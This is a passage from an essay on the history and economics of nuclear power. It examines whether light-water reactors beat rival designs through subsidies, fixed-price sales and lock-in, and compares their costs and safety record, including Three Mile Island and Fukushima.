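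Touran attributes the strong support for Shippingport to the Idaho prototype's good performance and to American officials' desire to stay ahead of the Soviet Union and catch up with Britain. (Touran also mentions good experience with a small Army reactor, but that one did not start up until 1957, too late to have influenced the choice.) These were reasons to build something soon that was sure to work. Weinberg said in 1954 that the aim was reliable power, not cheap power.

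Other designs were available. The AEC's five-year plan of 1954 included Shippingport and four experimental reactors:

- a boiling-water reactor
- a reactor with sodium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator
- a reactor with its fuel dissolved in liquid
- a sodium-cooled fast reactor meant to produce more fuel than it used

None of the five was gas-cooled, although Britain would open a full-scale gas-graphite station at Calder Hall in 1956. *Seawolf*'s leaks could not have been a reason for choosing water at Shippingport, because the AEC had committed to the station before either submarine went to sea.

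Shippingport began producing electricity in December 1957. It still had some naval features, including highly enriched uranium in its first core, but a power station also needed fuel that would last a long time in hot water. Plain uranium metal failed quickly, and uranium alloys did better but had other problems. While looking for a suitable fuel, researchers found that uranium oxide, a ceramic, worked surprisingly well. Later light-water reactors used it too, so Shippingport added to light water's lead as well as benefiting from it.

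The plant had many early faults. Valves drifted open, pieces of metal broke off and lodged in the turbine, and corrosion caused leaks in four steam generators. A fault similar to these leaks had helped end the Navy's use of sodium as a coolant. At Shippingport, though, water leaked into water, so the operators could make repairs and continue running the plant.

Shippingport worked, but it cost about ten times as much to build as a fossil-fuelled plant of the same size. A first plant of any type would have been expensive, and the AEC had not chosen this one for its price, so the high cost is not evidence that water was the wrong choice.

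### Accident and good engineering

The Navy would probably have chosen water for its submarines even under a different officer. Zinn had favoured water or helium before Rickover turned to water, and Etherington reached much the same view from the design studies. Rickover's impatience affected the timing of the choice more than the outcome. If Mills had accepted the liquid-metal plan of 1947 and given sodium the head start, the Navy would probably still have run into leaks like *Seawolf*'s, and it proved willing to replace a working reactor with a different kind.

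Chance had more to do with the power station. The customer with the most money and the most urgent need happened to be a navy. General Electric's civilian reactor failed at the design stage just as the Soviet bomb made submarines urgent, and Eisenhower cancelled the carrier reactor when the AEC wanted a quick demonstration of civilian power. If the carrier project had survived, the AEC would have had to find another design team and might have started from a different reactor. Even then, the working prototype in Idaho would have been a strong reason to choose a water-cooled reactor.

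Some of the Navy's reasons also hold on land. Engineers at electricity companies knew water and steam as well as naval engineers did, and a leaking steam generator causes less trouble when both sides contain water. Compactness matters much less for a power station, which can spread over several hectares. The scarcity of uranium-235 is even a reason against using light water on land, because graphite and heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium.

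The light-water reactor's lead was therefore only partly contingent in the sense that the lock-in argument requires. Several of the reasons for it had little to do with how well the design suited a power station, but others would have counted in its favor in any fair comparison.

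## How light water spread through subsidies, fixed-price sales and cancelled rivals

When Shippingport opened at the end of 1957, light-water reactors had an engineering head start, but their electricity cost far too much to compete with coal. Over the next 18 years American utilities ordered about 240 more reactors, nearly all of them light-water. Governments paid for part of that change, and two manufacturers for much of the rest.

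### Eight trials for light water, one for each rival

In 1955 the AEC began inviting utilities to build demonstration plants with its help. Depending on the terms, it paid for research, supplied the fuel or owned the reactor itself. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a history written for the US Department of Energy, list 13 completed plants. Eight were light-water. The other five each tried something different:

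- Hallam, in Nebraska, used sodium as the coolant and graphite as the moderator. Its equipment kept failing, and the AEC gave up on the design in 1964.
- Piqua, in Ohio, used an organic liquid. It started its chain reaction two years after the builders had finished, and the AEC dropped the design that same year.
- Fermi, near Detroit, was a sodium-cooled fast reactor. Part of its core melted in 1966.
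- The Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor used heavy water. Delays and operating problems kept that design from competing in time.
- Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, used helium and graphite. It worked, but not until 1967, when the rush to order light-water plants had already begun.

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light water proved the cheapest and most reliable design in these trials, and that the AEC narrowed its support for that reason. This is real evidence that light water won on merit, but it is weaker than it looks because light water had eight chances and the Navy's work behind it. One of the eight, Pathfinder, also failed. It was a boiling-water plant meant to superheat its steam inside the reactor, and it never entered commercial operation. Other boiling-water plants were running well, so nobody rejected the whole family because of it. Hallam's failure, however, ended the sodium-graphite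 line, even though a smaller experimental sodium-graphite reactor had succeeded and Hallam's designers had departed from it in important ways. The AEC behaved much like the planner in Cowan's slot-machine problem, who gives up on an unfamiliar design after one bad result.

The government also limited what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident. General Electric and Westinghouse had both told Congress that they would not sell commercial reactors without such protection, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provided it. By the lowest estimate that Gillespie and colleagues cite, the protection was worth about $14 billion up to 2005, while the AEC's civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972 cost $12.7 billion (both in 2010 dollars). The act covered every type of reactor, but it helped light water indirectly by enlarging the market when light-water reactors were the main type on sale.

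### American credit and fuel for Europe

Western Europe had less cheap coal than the United States and more reason to want reactors soon. In 1958 the US government signed an agreement with Euratom, the atomic energy organization of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The two planned to install about 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, most of it by the end of 1963. The plants had to use reactor types that the United States had already developed to an advanced stage. A US government progress report, published by the State Department, described them as "U.S.-type enriched fueled reactors of proven design".

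Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation* (1958) set generous terms. The plants would cost up to $350 million, of which the United States would lend up to $135 million. Each side would spend about $50 million over five years on research into the same types of reactor. The AEC would sell Euratom uranium containing up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, with the option of deferred payment, and the United States was prepared to buy back surplus plutonium from the plants for up to ten years.

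The fuel supply mattered most for the choice of design. No member of Euratom could enrich uranium on an industrial scale in 1958, but the United States had large enrichment plants left over from its weapons programme. Its offer of a long-term supply on credit removed much of the practical case for natural-uranium designs, though buyers would still depend on a foreign government for fuel.

Garigliano, a 150-megawatt plant between Rome and Naples, was one of the first beneficiaries. Its history is unusually well documented because the World Bank lent $40 million of the $66.4 million cost. This was the Bank's only nuclear loan, and Mascolo (2020), in *Tennessee valley in Southern Italy*, writes that the plant was meant as a model for other countries. According to the World Bank's *Appraisal of the SENN Nuclear Power Plant* (1959), the Italian company SENN invited manufacturers to offer whatever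 type of reactor they thought best at a firm price. It received nine bids from British, French and American companies. Britain's atomic energy authority reviewed the gas-graphite designs, and Argonne National Laboratory, which had produced the basic design of the Navy's water reactor, reviewed those that used enriched uranium. SENN chose a boiling-water reactor from General Electric.

This was about as close as anyone came in the 1950s to an open commercial contest between the designs, and light water won. But SENN expected to get its enriched uranium through Euratom, so the American offer had already given light water an advantage. The World Bank calculated that Garigliano's electricity would cost SENN about as much as electricity from an oil-fired plant. When the Bank excluded taxes on oil, which were not a real cost to the Italian economy, the nuclear plant was about 15% more expensive.

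The Euratom programme fell well short of its target, and only three plants were built under the agreement. A later report published by the State Department acknowledged that a coal surplus and new energy discoveries had made reactors less urgent. Italy had not yet committed to one design. Between 1958 and 1961, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, different Italian companies began building a British Magnox reactor, a General Electric boiling-water reactor and a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor.

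Even a few foreign orders were valuable to the American manufacturers. They went seven years without selling a large plant except abroad, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*.

### Oyster Creek and the fixed-price plants

In the United States, small light-water plants produced expensive electricity. Engineers expected the cost per kilowatt to fall sharply in plants of 200 to 400 megawatts or more, but utilities would not risk building one. In 1962 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy set aside $20 million to subsidize plants of commercial size, and Westinghouse sold two, San Onofre in California and Connecticut Yankee. Even after the subsidy, they cost the buyers about $180 per kilowatt, compared with $110–160 for coal plants. These figures come from *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), an economic history of the industry's first two decades.

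Westinghouse sold both plants on turnkey contracts, under which the manufacturer designs, builds and licenses the whole plant for a fixed price and pays for any overrun. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, on the same kind of contract but without a subsidy. A 1964 article quoted in Atomic Insights' *GE BWR's Like Oyster Creek and Vermont Yankee Were Originally Designed For* gives the price as $68 million for 515 megawatts, or $132 per kilowatt. Because nuclear fuel was cheaper than coal, the utility was the first in America that could expect to save money by choosing nuclear power.

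John McKitterick, a planner at General Electric, later recalled the company's fear that every delay in winning orders made it more likely that a competing technology would overtake its own. Liebowitz and Margolis see selling the first units at a loss as the remedy for a neglected technology. With light water, the owners of the leading technology did this, partly to shut out later competitors. None of the rival designs had a backer willing to spend on the same scale.

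Westinghouse matched the offer, and for two and a half years both companies sold plants at or near the Oyster Creek price. Sources disagree about how many. Montgomery and Quirk count 13 fixed-price plants, seven from General Electric and six from Westinghouse. Gillespie and colleagues count 14 because they include a contract that capped the price instead of fixing it. Some accounts give 12, perhaps because they leave out San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee, the two of the 14 with a government subsidy, but other definitions could also produce that number.

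The plants cost far more than the manufacturers had charged. Using AEC cost estimates, Montgomery and Quirk put General Electric's loss at $608 million and Westinghouse's at $471 million. On average, the companies spent about $1.86 for every dollar their customers reported paying. Montgomery and Quirk call the figures educated guesses, but executives of the two companies told the RAND researcher William Mooz that the companies had together lost around $1 billion.

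Montgomery and Quirk doubt that the manufacturers deliberately spent a billion dollars to capture the market. The companies probably did mean to subsidize their first plants, but by far less than that. In the usual account, General Electric expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but to break even if it sold two more such plants. Most of the overrun had causes that appeared only after the companies had stopped offering fixed prices in mid-1966. For example, construction wages, which had been rising by about 5% a year, began to rise by 30%.

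### Orders ahead of experience

Reactor orders jumped from 7 in 1965 to 21 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, even though most came without a guaranteed price and utilities now had to bear the overruns themselves. Montgomery and Quirk suggest that utilities kept ordering because coal plants were getting more expensive, nuclear plants protected them against shortages of other fuels, and the earlier fixed-price plants had persuaded them that large reactors would work. Regulators also encouraged orders by letting utilities earn a return on the capital they invested, so a plant that was expensive to build and cheap to run could raise their allowed profits.

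These buyers ordered plants before any comparable one was running. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with a full year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average new order was for 926. (Montgomery and Quirk also list a 265-megawatt unit in service from 1962. This matches Indian Point 1, which got part of its output from an oil-fired superheater.) About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek began commercial operation in late 1969, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Orders had reached 70,000 megawatts by the time the first full-scale plants were running.

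The optimism was not confined to salesmen. In 1966 Alvin Weinberg, who by then directed Oak Ridge and was developing a rival reactor there, predicted that the plants ordered that year would make electricity 25% more cheaply than coal. The estimates for plants ordered without a fixed price show how wrong the industry was about construction costs:

| Year of order | First average estimate, per kilowatt | Average estimate in April 1976, per kilowatt |
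|---|---|---|
| 1966 | $122 | $429 |
| 1967 | $148 | $539 |
| 1968 | $156 | $578 |
| 1969 | $208 | $701 |
| 1970 | $217 | $501 |

General inflation explains only part of this, since prices across the economy rose 67% between 1968 and 1976. Utilities that ordered in 1970 still made roughly the same mistake as those that ordered in 1966, because few of the earlier plants had been finished.

This path to lock-in differs from the one in Cowan's model, where the planner sees how each trial turns out before choosing again. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors before they saw how the first turned out, so a bad result would have come too late to switch those orders to another design.

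### France changes course

France had resisted light water longer than any other Euratom country. Its atomic energy commission, the CEA, had developed gas-graphite reactors that ran on natural uranium and could also make plutonium for weapons. President Charles de Gaulle valued these reactors because they made France independent of American fuel. The state electricity company, EDF, which had to sell the power, had been pressing for several years to try light water to reduce costs.

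The French government chose light water in November 1969, under Georges Pompidou, who had become president after de Gaulle resigned that April. Cowan wrongly dates the change of policy to de Gaulle's death, which came in November 1970. Framatome, a French company, built the new reactors under licence from Westinghouse.

De Gaulle's departure made the decision politically possible, but events in America had done much to convince EDF. EDF was a partner in a pressurized-water plant at Chooz, near the Belgian border, one of three built under the Euratom agreement. It also saw that American utilities had ordered 68 reactors in three years. A design with that many customers would have many suppliers and a large export market, whereas France would have had to keep improving gas-graphite reactors largely at its own expense. Arthur describes increasing returns of this kind. But the American costs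 that made light water look cheap in 1969 were still mostly fixed prices and estimates, so France was joining a majority that had formed before anyone knew what the reactors would cost.

### The AEC bets on the breeder

By the late 1960s light water no longer needed the AEC's help, and the agency turned to the type of reactor it expected to come next. Milton Shaw, who had worked under Hyman Rickover and led the team that built Shippingport, had become head of AEC reactor development in 1964. From about 1968 he put the division's resources into a single design, the sodium-cooled fast breeder, which makes more fuel than it uses. In *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Rofer (2015) writes that the AEC ended research on other designs at its national laboratories and cut back its safety research, and that Los Alamos closed its reactor division, where Rofer was a young employee at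 the time.

The choice made some sense at the time, because most experts thought that uranium was scarce, and if so, only breeders could keep nuclear power going for long. The breeder was supposed to replace light water, so Shaw was not trying to protect light water, but the choice left it without a competitor. The breeder cost more and took longer than planned, prospectors found more uranium, and the prototype at Clinch River in Tennessee was never finished. By then the alternatives had lost their staff and funds. Allen (1976), in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, concluded that a programme should not concentrate all its effort on one project.

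Rofer goes a little too far in saying that the AEC abandoned everything else. Gas cooling lost its place in the laboratories, and a helium-cooled reactor at Los Alamos closed in 1970 after running for about a year. But it survived in industry, where General Atomics built a helium-cooled plant at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado and sold several larger ones in the early 1970s. The larger orders all fell through in the mid-1970s, when electricity demand grew more slowly and utilities were cancelling light-water plants too.

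Molten salt had no such commercial outlet. The main evidence for it came from the Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment, which Oak Ridge ran from 1965 to 1969 at up to about 8 megawatts of heat, for the equivalent of about a year and a half at full power. The salt remained stable under radiation, and operators could add fuel while the reactor was running. In 1968 the reactor became the first to run on uranium-233, a fuel that can be made from thorium. This was a good record for an experimental reactor, but it did not show that the design could work as a power station. The experiment made no electricity, bred no fuel and did not include the chemical plant that a breeder would need to clean its salt continuously.

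The AEC gave its official reasons for caution in a 1972 evaluation. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, would leak through hot metal, and the salt-cleaning process was unproven. Fission products had caused small cracks in the alloy that held the salt. Maintenance would be hard because the whole fuel circuit would be radioactive, and industry had shown little interest. The AEC stopped the programme in early 1973 and restarted it on a small scale the next year. Its successor agency ended it in 1976, citing the budget.

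These problems were real, but the fast breeder had serious ones too, and two American breeders had already suffered partial meltdowns. H. G. MacPherson, who had led the molten-salt work, argued in *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure* (1985) that the breeder's earlier start mattered more. The breeder had money and supporters at many sites, while molten salt had them only at Oak Ridge, and the AEC would not divert large sums to a competitor. This is a lock-in argument about research budgets, and MacPherson had an obvious stake in it. Rofer, who regrets the cancellations, still describes the 1960s experiments as barely proof of concept.

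### Did light water get cheaper as it spread?

Cowan's account is right only if adoption improved light-water reactors. Early studies seemed to confirm that it did. Joskow and Rozanski (1979) found that nuclear plants ran more reliably as their operators gained experience. Mooz (1978) found that plants cost less when the engineering firm had already worked on others, and Zimmerman (1982) also found that construction experience lowered costs.

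These findings are compatible with rising costs overall, because the studies estimated the effect of experience with other influences held constant, and those other influences raised costs substantially. According to Gillespie and colleagues, plants finished after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones, after adjusting for inflation.

At first, the ordering boom itself helped raise costs. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increase before 1970 to bottlenecks. A survey of delayed plants found labour problems at 28 and late pressure vessels at 21. The AEC, swamped with applications, took about 12 months to approve construction of a plant if the owner applied in mid-1966, and 41 months if the owner applied in mid-1970. Up to that point, light water got more expensive as it spread, much as hydroelectric dams do. For the cost increase after 1970, Montgomery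 and Quirk give more weight to environmental reviews, stricter safety standards and legal challenges.

Utilities had also expected large reactors to cost less per kilowatt. A 1986 analysis by the US Energy Information Administration, which Gillespie and colleagues reproduce, shows why they did not. With other factors held constant, the cost per kilowatt, *C*, varied with a plant's capacity, *S*, and its construction time, *T*, as *C* ∝ *S*^−0.57 × *T*^1.21. If construction time stayed the same, doubling the capacity would cut the cost per kilowatt by about a third. But construction time also grew with size, as *T* ∝ *S*^0.73, so doubling the capacity lengthened construction by about 66%. Together these give *C* ∝ *S*^0.32, so a plant twice as large cost about 25% more per kilowatt.

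The same analysis found no statistically significant effect of an outside contractor's experience on cost. The structure of the industry may explain this. Of the 61 American utilities with nuclear plants, 31 bought only one reactor and seven managed their own construction, so utilities often had no later plant where they could apply what they had learned.

Grubler (2010) estimated that construction costs also rose substantially in real terms in France, even though a single utility, EDF, built dozens of similar reactors there and should have been better placed to learn from experience. He called this "negative learning". Using better figures later published by France's national audit office, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) found a much smaller rise. Costs went up when EDF moved to larger, new designs but tended to fall when it built the same design again.

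Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) gathered costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found no universal cost trend. Costs rose sharply in the United States, rose more gently in France and fell in South Korea. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) objected that the study left out interest paid during construction, which is large when building takes a decade, and that its data on early demonstration reactors were misleading. Critics also pointed out that nobody had independently verified the South Korean figures.

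Fixed-price plants raise a similar problem for any claim that American costs fell early. Gillespie and colleagues, using the Lovering data, give an average of $3,103 per kilowatt for General Electric's demonstration plants and $1,133 for its fixed-price plants. If the second figure reflects what customers paid, adding Montgomery and Quirk's estimate of General Electric's losses would raise it to about $2,000. Costs would then have fallen by about a third instead of nearly two-thirds, and partly because the plants were larger.

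Experience therefore improved light-water reactors, most clearly in their reliability and where a builder repeated one design. It did not make them cheaper overall, so the steady gains in Arthur's model describe their construction costs poorly. Adoption more dependably expanded the fuel supply, the pool of trained operators, the number of licensed manufacturers and regulators' knowledge of the design. Light water also spread partly because utilities ordered reactors in the expectation that costs would fall. When the real costs became clear in the mid-1970s, American utilities cancelled nuclear plants faster than they ordered them, rather than turning to another kind of reactor.

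## Whether light water was the worse choice on cost and safety

The argument's third premise is that a better and safer reactor lost to light water. Cowan's 1990 paper is mostly about whether a rival would have been cheaper. Its oldest evidence is a pair of forecasts from the first United Nations conference on atomic energy, held in Geneva in 1955. The forecast cost of electricity was 4.7 mills per kilowatt-hour from gas-graphite reactors and 14.7 from light-water reactors (a mill is a tenth of a cent). Cowan also cites Project Size-Up, an early American comparison of reactor types.

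### Forecasts, load factors and Canadian costs

A threefold gap is large, but nobody had run a commercial reactor of either kind in 1955. In 1968, after a decade of light-water construction, American utilities still underestimated the cost of new plants by a factor of about 2.2, even after adjusting for general inflation. The Geneva figures were a good reason to try gas-graphite reactors, but they are weak evidence of what those reactors would have cost.

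Other early studies, by American industry, favoured light water, and some companies invested their own money in it. Ten New England utilities paid the whole capital cost of Yankee Rowe, a pressurized-water plant in Massachusetts, and built it for 23% less than they had projected, according to Touran. But another group of utilities spent more than a year comparing designs and chose a reactor moderated by heavy water and cooled by carbon dioxide. These utilities operated where coal was cheapest, so a reactor would have had the hardest time competing there. They built test loops for the coolant but never built the reactor.

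Operating records are better evidence than forecasts. A plant's load factor is the electricity it generates as a share of what it would generate at full power all year. In Cowan's figures, light-water and gas-graphite plants both averaged 63%, and heavy-water plants averaged 73%. A higher load factor lowers the cost of nuclear electricity because most of that cost is the cost of building the plant. If a plant has fixed costs of *F* dollars a year per kilowatt of capacity and a load factor of *L*, its fixed cost per kilowatt-hour is *F*/(8,760 × *L*) dollars, since a year has 8,760 hours. If two plants have the same *F*, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour is 16% higher at a load factor of 63% than at 73%.

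Light water has since done much better. The average load factor of American plants rose from 50% to 90% over three decades, according to *“Advanced” Isn’t Always Better* (Lyman, 2021), a review of alternative reactors for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Raising the load factor from 63% to 90% cuts the fixed cost of each kilowatt-hour by 30%. Plants have also lasted longer than their owners expected, and Weinberg (2003) thought in *New Life for Nuclear Power* that this could significantly alter the industry's prospects. But these gains came after light water had won, when its operators had far more plants to learn from than anyone else. They don't show that light water was the better design at the start, because in Arthur's model whichever technology wins improves.

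Cowan also cites comparisons in which CANDU electricity cost less than light-water electricity, but these reflect differences between national industries as well as between reactors. *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984), a study from a research institute in Oak Ridge, reports that one utility and one manufacturer did most of the building in Canada and did their own engineering. In the United States, 43 utilities or groups of utilities ran reactors, and the industry had four manufacturers and at least 12 engineering firms. With the Canadian arrangement, Ontario might have built light-water reactors cheaply too.

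Cowan concedes that nobody can prove light water inferior, because rival designs were never developed as fully. Costs also varied widely among light-water reactors. Weinberg and colleagues give an average of $587 per kilowatt for American plants finished before 1981 and a range from $1,100 to $3,500 or more for those due later in the decade, all in 1983 dollars. That sixfold spread is about twice the gap between reactor types in the Geneva forecasts. The early plants were economical. In 1982 nuclear electricity in the United States cost 11% less on average than electricity from coal.

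### The rivals that Americans built

American companies built several of the rival designs, and most of them ran badly. The failures were rarely due to carelessness. Atomics International prepared for Hallam, the sodium-graphite plant in Nebraska, by running a smaller reactor in California, then building a full-size fuel-handling machine and practising with it in hot sodium. At Hallam, the metal cladding that kept sodium out of the graphite ruptured. The graphite swelled and closed off the channels through which the sodium flowed.

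The reactor at Piqua, Ohio, supplied a fifth of the city's electricity in 1965. It used an oily hydrocarbon as both coolant and moderator. This liquid needs little pressure and hardly corrodes ordinary steel, but heat and radiation break it down. In 1966 operators found two control rods sticking because of a hard carbon deposit inside the core. Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor, partially melted down after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The owners repaired and restarted it, but it never ran well.

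Gas cooling had a mixed record. In 1956 Congress's atomic energy committee, impressed by the British reactors, directed the AEC to build a gas-cooled plant at Oak Ridge. According to Touran, neither contractor had experience with such a reactor, and the development team had little commitment to a project imposed from above. Costs soared, and in 1966 the AEC cancelled the plant just before loading the fuel. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado did run, but water leaked into its helium from the bearings of its gas circulators, and the owner closed it in 1989. Germany closed its own large helium-cooled plant, the THTR-300, the same year, after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power, according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article from GRS, Germany's reactor-safety organization.

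Touran thinks the contrast between these plants and the steady running of Yankee Rowe and Dresden, a boiling-water plant in Illinois, is the fundamental reason light water came to dominate. The contrast is real, but it leaves out light water's own failures. At least four American reactors superheated their steam inside the core, and Touran says they mostly ran "pathetically". The rivals' faults were mainly in components that engineers can redesign, such as cladding and bearings. Touran says very few of the abandoned designs have proved hopeless, and most of their developers believed they needed another five to ten years. A utility in 1965 could already buy a light-water reactor that worked, so it had no reason to wait.

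### How a light-water core melts

People who say that a safer reactor lost often mean the molten salt reactor. *Technology lock-in accidents*, a blog post, says light water blocked designs that were "both safer and more economical". Park (2012), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, argues more generally that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Alvin Weinberg, quoted in Atomic Insights' *Alvin Weinberg’s liquid fuel reactors*, wrote that the pressurized-water reactor did not come about because it was "cheap or inherently safer than other reactors". His statement is good evidence about the Navy's reasons, but whether light water is more dangerous depends on what happens in the core when something breaks.

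A large pressurized-water reactor produces about 100 kilowatts of heat in every litre of its core. This compactness suited submarines, but it leaves little material to absorb decay heat. If cooling stops, the temperature rises at roughly *fq*/*C*, where *q* is the heat produced per litre at full power, *f* is the fraction that continues as decay heat, and *C* is the heat needed to warm a litre of core by one degree. Weinberg and colleagues calculated that *q* is large enough for the water in a 1,000-megawatt plant to warm by about 30°C a minute even after the control rods have stopped the chain reaction, so safety systems have only minutes to restore cooling.

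The high pressure in a light-water reactor makes the core harder to keep cool in an accident. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, nearly half of the escaping water flashes into steam, and the core can lose most of its coolant in less than a minute. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel still produces decay heat, so emergency pumps have to refill the vessel. Engineers had long experience with boilers and their dangers. *A complicated way of boiling water*, a history of nuclear safety, describes how many reactor safety rules combine measures against radiation with older industrial rules for preventing steam explosions.

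If the core stays dry, the fuel itself creates another hazard. The uranium oxide sits inside tubes, called cladding, made of a zirconium alloy. Above about 1,200°C, zirconium reacts quickly with steam:

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂

The reaction between steam and zirconium, the metal that made the submarine reactor possible, gives off heat, which makes it go faster. Each kilogram of zirconium that reacts produces about half a cubic metre of hydrogen. A large core contains more than 20 tonnes of zirconium, so the reaction can fill a reactor building with explosive gas.

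Light water's main safety advantage is that boiling slows the chain reaction, but the boiling can come too late. In January 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small boiling-water reactor that the US Army was testing in Idaho, lifted the central control rod about 20 inches instead of 4. The power rose to around 20 gigawatts before the water had time to boil. Steam then threw a column of water against the vessel's lid, and the accident killed all three men present.

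Manufacturers and regulators responded to these hazards by adding equipment such as backup pumps and power supplies. According to Weinberg and colleagues, light water thereby lost much of the simplicity that had attracted the Navy. Earthquake protection alone added about $150 million to the cost of an average plant, and the stiff pipework it required made inspection and repair harder. Staff at 11 American utilities told interviewers they believed their reactors were safe, but that layers of uncoordinated safety equipment might often make them less safe.

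### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a pressurized-water plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the control rods shut down the chain reaction. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. The control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators attributed the signs of escaping coolant to a leak they already knew about. They also misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling. Within two hours, a partial meltdown was all but inevitable, according to *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate*, an essay in *The New Atlantis*.

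About half the core melted. Some ten hours after the accident began, hydrogen produced by the cladding burned inside the containment, the thick-walled building around the reactor. The containment held, and little radioactive material escaped. The accident showed the weakness of a compact, pressurized core and the value of the containment that light-water plants have around it.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, three boiling-water reactors shut down as intended after the earthquake of March 11, 2011. The tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators, and the plant lost reliable cooling. The water boiled away, all three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions blew apart three reactor buildings. One of these buildings housed a reactor with no fuel in its core, but hydrogen had entered the building through shared pipes.

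Preventing this required surprisingly little water. A day after shutdown, a 1,000-megawatt station still produces 12 megawatts of decay heat, which can boil away roughly 400 tonnes of water a day. A single fire engine can pump that much, but it cannot force water into a vessel at 70 atmospheres. The operators at Fukushima therefore had to release the pressure first, without working instruments or normal power. All reactors produce decay heat, but the combination with high pressure and zirconium made it especially hard to control at Fukushima.

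Radiation from Fukushima is known to have killed one worker by 2018, though an essay in The New Atlantis points out that nobody tracked the health of many subcontracted cleanup workers. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath. The essay puts the cost to taxpayers at $188 billion.

Some of the danger also came from scaling up the submarine reactor. A core produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface, so doubling its dimensions gives it eight times the heat and only four times the surface. The Navy's small reactors are therefore easier to keep cool than the large civilian ones that followed. A large sodium-cooled or gas-cooled core would have had the same disadvantage.

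### What can go wrong in the other designs

Graphite can burn. In October 1957, operators at Windscale in north-west England were heating a graphite reactor to release energy that radiation had stored in the graphite when fuel caught fire. It burned for days, and the authorities banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. The reactor made plutonium for weapons, and fans cooled it by blowing air through it and up a chimney. Gas-graphite power stations circulate carbon dioxide in a closed circuit, which makes such a fire much less likely, but air must be kept out.

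The Soviet RBMK reactor at Chernobyl was unstable because of how it combined graphite with ordinary water. The graphite slowed the neutrons, while the water mainly cooled the fuel and absorbed some neutrons. When water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing them, so the power rose and made more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. On April 26, 1986, during a badly run test, operators tried to shut down the reactor with control rods whose graphite tips briefly increased the reaction. The power surged and the reactor exploded. In a light-water reactor, the water is what slows the neutrons, so the power falls when it boils. Gas-graphite reactors also avoid the RBMK's flaw, because carbon dioxide absorbs hardly any neutrons.

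CANDU reactors, light water's main commercial rival, have a milder version of the same problem. When the coolant in the tubes boils, the heavy water in the tank keeps slowing neutrons, so the power tends to rise. CANDU plants have two separate fast shutdown systems for this reason. But the cool water in the tank can also absorb heat if the fuel loses its coolant. Weinberg and colleagues found little difference in safety between CANDU and light water, though they warned that the available risk studies were too uneven for a detailed comparison.

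Sodium leaks troubled civilian plants as well as *Seawolf*. One in 1995 caused a fire that kept Japan's Monju reactor shut for more than 14 years. In Lyman's view, the larger danger is that boiling sodium typically increases a fast reactor's power, which designers can't fully prevent at commercial size. Small sodium reactors can nevertheless withstand serious failures. In 1986 engineers in Idaho disabled the automatic shutdown of Experimental Breeder Reactor II and switched off its main pumps at full power. The core heated up and expanded, more neutrons escaped, and the chain reaction died away without damaging the reactor.

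The blog post is right that molten salt eliminates the high-pressure water, the steam explosions and the zirconium, but wrong that the engineering problems of the salt are "readily solved". Hot fuel salt is highly corrosive, and Lyman warns that if cooling stops, it can heat up enough to destroy the reactor within minutes. A drain plug helps only if it melts in time. The fuel also continuously gives off radioactive gases, which a solid-fuel reactor keeps inside its cladding. Some of these gases decay into caesium-137, the main long-lasting contaminant at Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the plant has to trap and store them. Problems can also arise long after a reactor shuts down. In 1994, workers at Oak Ridge discovered that uranium had moved out of the stored salt of the 1960s experiment and into the pipes of its gas system.

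### Reactors that cool themselves

Weinberg and colleagues did not think existing light-water reactors were unsafe. They accepted a proposed American safety goal of no more than one core melt in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and judged that light-water, CANDU and helium-cooled reactors all met it. They worried about a future with several times as many reactors. At that rate, a world with 500 reactors would have a core melt every 20 years on average, and a world with 5,000 would have one every two years.

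Light water's whole record, including Three Mile Island, falls well short of that goal. Light-water power reactors have run for very roughly 15,000 reactor-years, and four of their cores have melted, in two accidents. One core has melted per 3,750 reactor-years or so, which is nearly three times the rate the goal allows, and there has been one accident per 7,500 or so. With so few events, the true rates could be well above or below these.

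Weinberg and colleagues therefore recommended developing reactors that would rely on physical principles for safety instead of on equipment and operators. Their first choice, a Swedish design called PIUS, was itself a light-water reactor. It would sit at the bottom of a large pool of water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. Pumps would keep the reactor's water separate from the pool. If the pumps stopped, pool water would flow in, end the chain reaction and carry away the heat. The study found no sequence of events that would melt the core, but nobody ever built a PIUS reactor.

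Their other main candidate was a small helium-cooled reactor, a kind that China now operates commercially. China's HTR-PM plant has two of these reactors, each producing 250 megawatts of heat. The fuel consists of grains about a millimetre across, coated in carbon and silicon carbide and packed into graphite balls. Each litre of the core produces only about 3 kilowatts. By the formula above, the core's temperature would rise about one-thirtieth as fast as in a large pressurized-water reactor with the same decay-heat fraction and heat capacity.

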